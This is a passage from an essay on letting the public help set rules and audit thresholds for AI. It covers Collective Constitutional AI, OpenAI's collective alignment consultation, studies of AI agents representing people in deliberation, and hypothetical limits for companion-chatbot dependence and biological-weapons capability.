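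A 2021 Cochrane review by Lowe and colleagues found only five trials of shared decisions about how health services are run, and judged the evidence on the effects of such decisions very uncertain. Supporters of lay votes on AI audits can therefore point to a change in criteria in health care, but not to a proven benefit for health.

### Letting the public shape rules for AI

Governments have consulted the public online for years. *AI-Voyager* lists Finland's request for ideas on an off-road traffic law and Taiwan's use of Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements. In 2023 researchers from Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

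They asked 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, how a chatbot should behave. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained. To select among them, they divided participants into two opinion groups and calculated

$$\text{consensus} = P(\text{agree in group A}) \times P(\text{agree in group B})$$

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 86 per cent of each group agree with a statement, the score is about 0.74. If 99 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B agree, overall support is still 86 per cent, but the score is only 0.59. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first statement would get in.

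*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the method is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right, because the formula protects large opinion groups but not small ones. If 3 per cent of each group, perhaps people with a particular disability, reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, the statement still scores 0.94.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their rules, one on the public's and the other on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public's rules put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well in language and mathematics. Human raters found little difference in helpfulness. Their other score is hard to interpret because the paper calls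 it "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

These results show that public rules needn't make a model less capable, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed the rules. In February 2025, *C3AI* still described how far such a model follows a particular principle as uninvestigated. Huang and colleagues also made important choices themselves, such as setting the cut-off so that the public's rules contained 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

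OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were most common over political, sexual and graphic content and over criticism of conspiracy theories.

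OpenAI adopted some of the changes the responses suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. The exercise was therefore a consultation, in which about 1,000 people influenced the rules but OpenAI made the final decisions. The 80 per cent figure also depends on how the ranking model interpreted the rules, and OpenAI had trained that model on data about human preferences.

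More recent work tests whether AI agents could represent people in discussions those people have no time or permission to join. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first ran 1,000 discussions between agents representing invented people, about rules for groups of AI agents. The agents agreed almost at once on written statements, so the researchers gave them the harder task of dividing a fixed budget among four safety priorities.

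In 5,947 simulated discussions, they measured an agent's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one its person wanted:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4} |p_i - g_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the percentage that the person wanted for priority $i$, and $g_i$ is the group's percentage. If someone wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the group chose 30, 30, 20 and 20, the similarity is 90. Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write at length, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the four other models. A person's influence on the decision could therefore depend on how well they instruct an agent and which model they can afford.

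The researchers then had 746 people each try three methods: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the budget alone. They liked joining in best and the single model least. Sending an agent closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between those two methods and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

But even participants who joined the discussion were talking to four AI agents, not to other people. The study measured what participants thought of the process, so it doesn't show that the budgets would make AI safer. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest that agents could also discuss information that companies can't share with the public. That might ease the problem of secrecy, but the person an agent represents couldn't check whether it had used that information well.

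Beltoft and colleagues simulated a different threat, participants who try to sabotage the rules. Their process stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding body. Organisers can't learn from the simulation how to fill those seats.

No study has measured whether letting users or affected people help set the criteria or decide the verdict improves a frontier AI audit. The experiments above concern rules for a model's behaviour or spending priorities, and none let participants set a risk limit that an auditor then applied. Researchers could adapt the Canadian trial by asking several committees, some with lay members and some without, to write criteria for the same system. Auditors would apply each committee's criteria, and the researchers would then check which ones predicted later complaints and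 injuries.

### A limit on dependence on a companion chatbot

Suppose a survey finds that 1 per cent of a companion chatbot's 2 million users, or 20,000 people, have repeatedly tried and failed to use it less. A version that ends long conversations sooner would reduce that number to 8,000, but 100,000 other users would lose some comfort on lonely evenings. Psychologists can improve these estimates, but they have no special authority to decide whether the change is worthwhile. This is a strong case for letting users help set the limit for a pass.

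Current users shouldn't decide alone, though. Someone who depends on the chatbot may oppose a limit for that reason, and the company could easily recruit its most enthusiastic customers. Former users and relatives would know about harms that current users don't see or won't admit. But relatives also have their own interests, and may disapprove of a friendship with the chatbot that does the user good.

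Participants would also need to weigh benefits and harms together. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged answers in isolation, for example ranking erotic content without considering emotional reliance. A committee for the companion chatbot should consider both the 12,000 people who would be helped and the 100,000 who would lose something.

If the committee still disagreed, it could label the rule "contested", Beltoft and colleagues' category for disagreements that persist after informed discussion, divide identifiable groups and concern values instead of facts. Researchers could study whether late-night use disturbs sleep, but whether adults should be free to prefer a chatbot to human company could remain contested. Suppose the majority set the limit at 1 per cent and the relatives wanted 0.4 per cent. An auditor who measured 0.7 per cent could report that the chatbot met the majority's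 limit but exceeded the relatives', and buyers or regulators could consider both results.

Lay members would have less to add to a finding based on that survey, since the auditor only has to compare two numbers. They could contribute more if auditors also read conversations to judge whether the chatbot discourages users from seeing their friends. Clinicians and former users could rate the same conversations separately, with the consent of the people in them, and the auditor could publish how often the two groups disagreed.

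### A threshold for biological weapons capability

Almost anyone could be a victim of a biological weapon, so a chatbot's users have no special claim to set the limit. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, sets it at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. There is no biological reason to choose 50 deaths instead of 5 or 500, so the public has as good a claim to help choose the figure as a developer does.

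However, a public panel's choice of limit might have little effect while experts disagree about the risk. Suppose the panel would accept a model that adds at most one expected death a year. If one expert estimates 10 expected deaths and another estimates 0.1, whether the model passes depends on whose estimate is used. The panel could still help by deciding how cautious to be when experts disagree, for example by requiring developers to meet the limit on the higher of two credible estimates. It might also decide that a small chance of a million deaths is worse than the same expected number of deaths spread over many accidents.

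The panel would not need to see the test questions or the model's answers to help decide what counts as a pass. Specialists with security clearance would run the tests and compare the results with the threshold. Having laypeople vote on the results would add little expertise and could expose dangerous information. A few lay observers with clearance could check that nobody changed the threshold after seeing the results, which requires less knowledge of biology than judging the results themselves.

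A national panel would also be deciding how much risk is acceptable for people in other countries, because a pandemic would cross borders. Huang and colleagues consulted only American adults, and OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English. An international panel would represent more of the people at risk, but it would take longer to organise, and governments would have to agree to enforce its limit.
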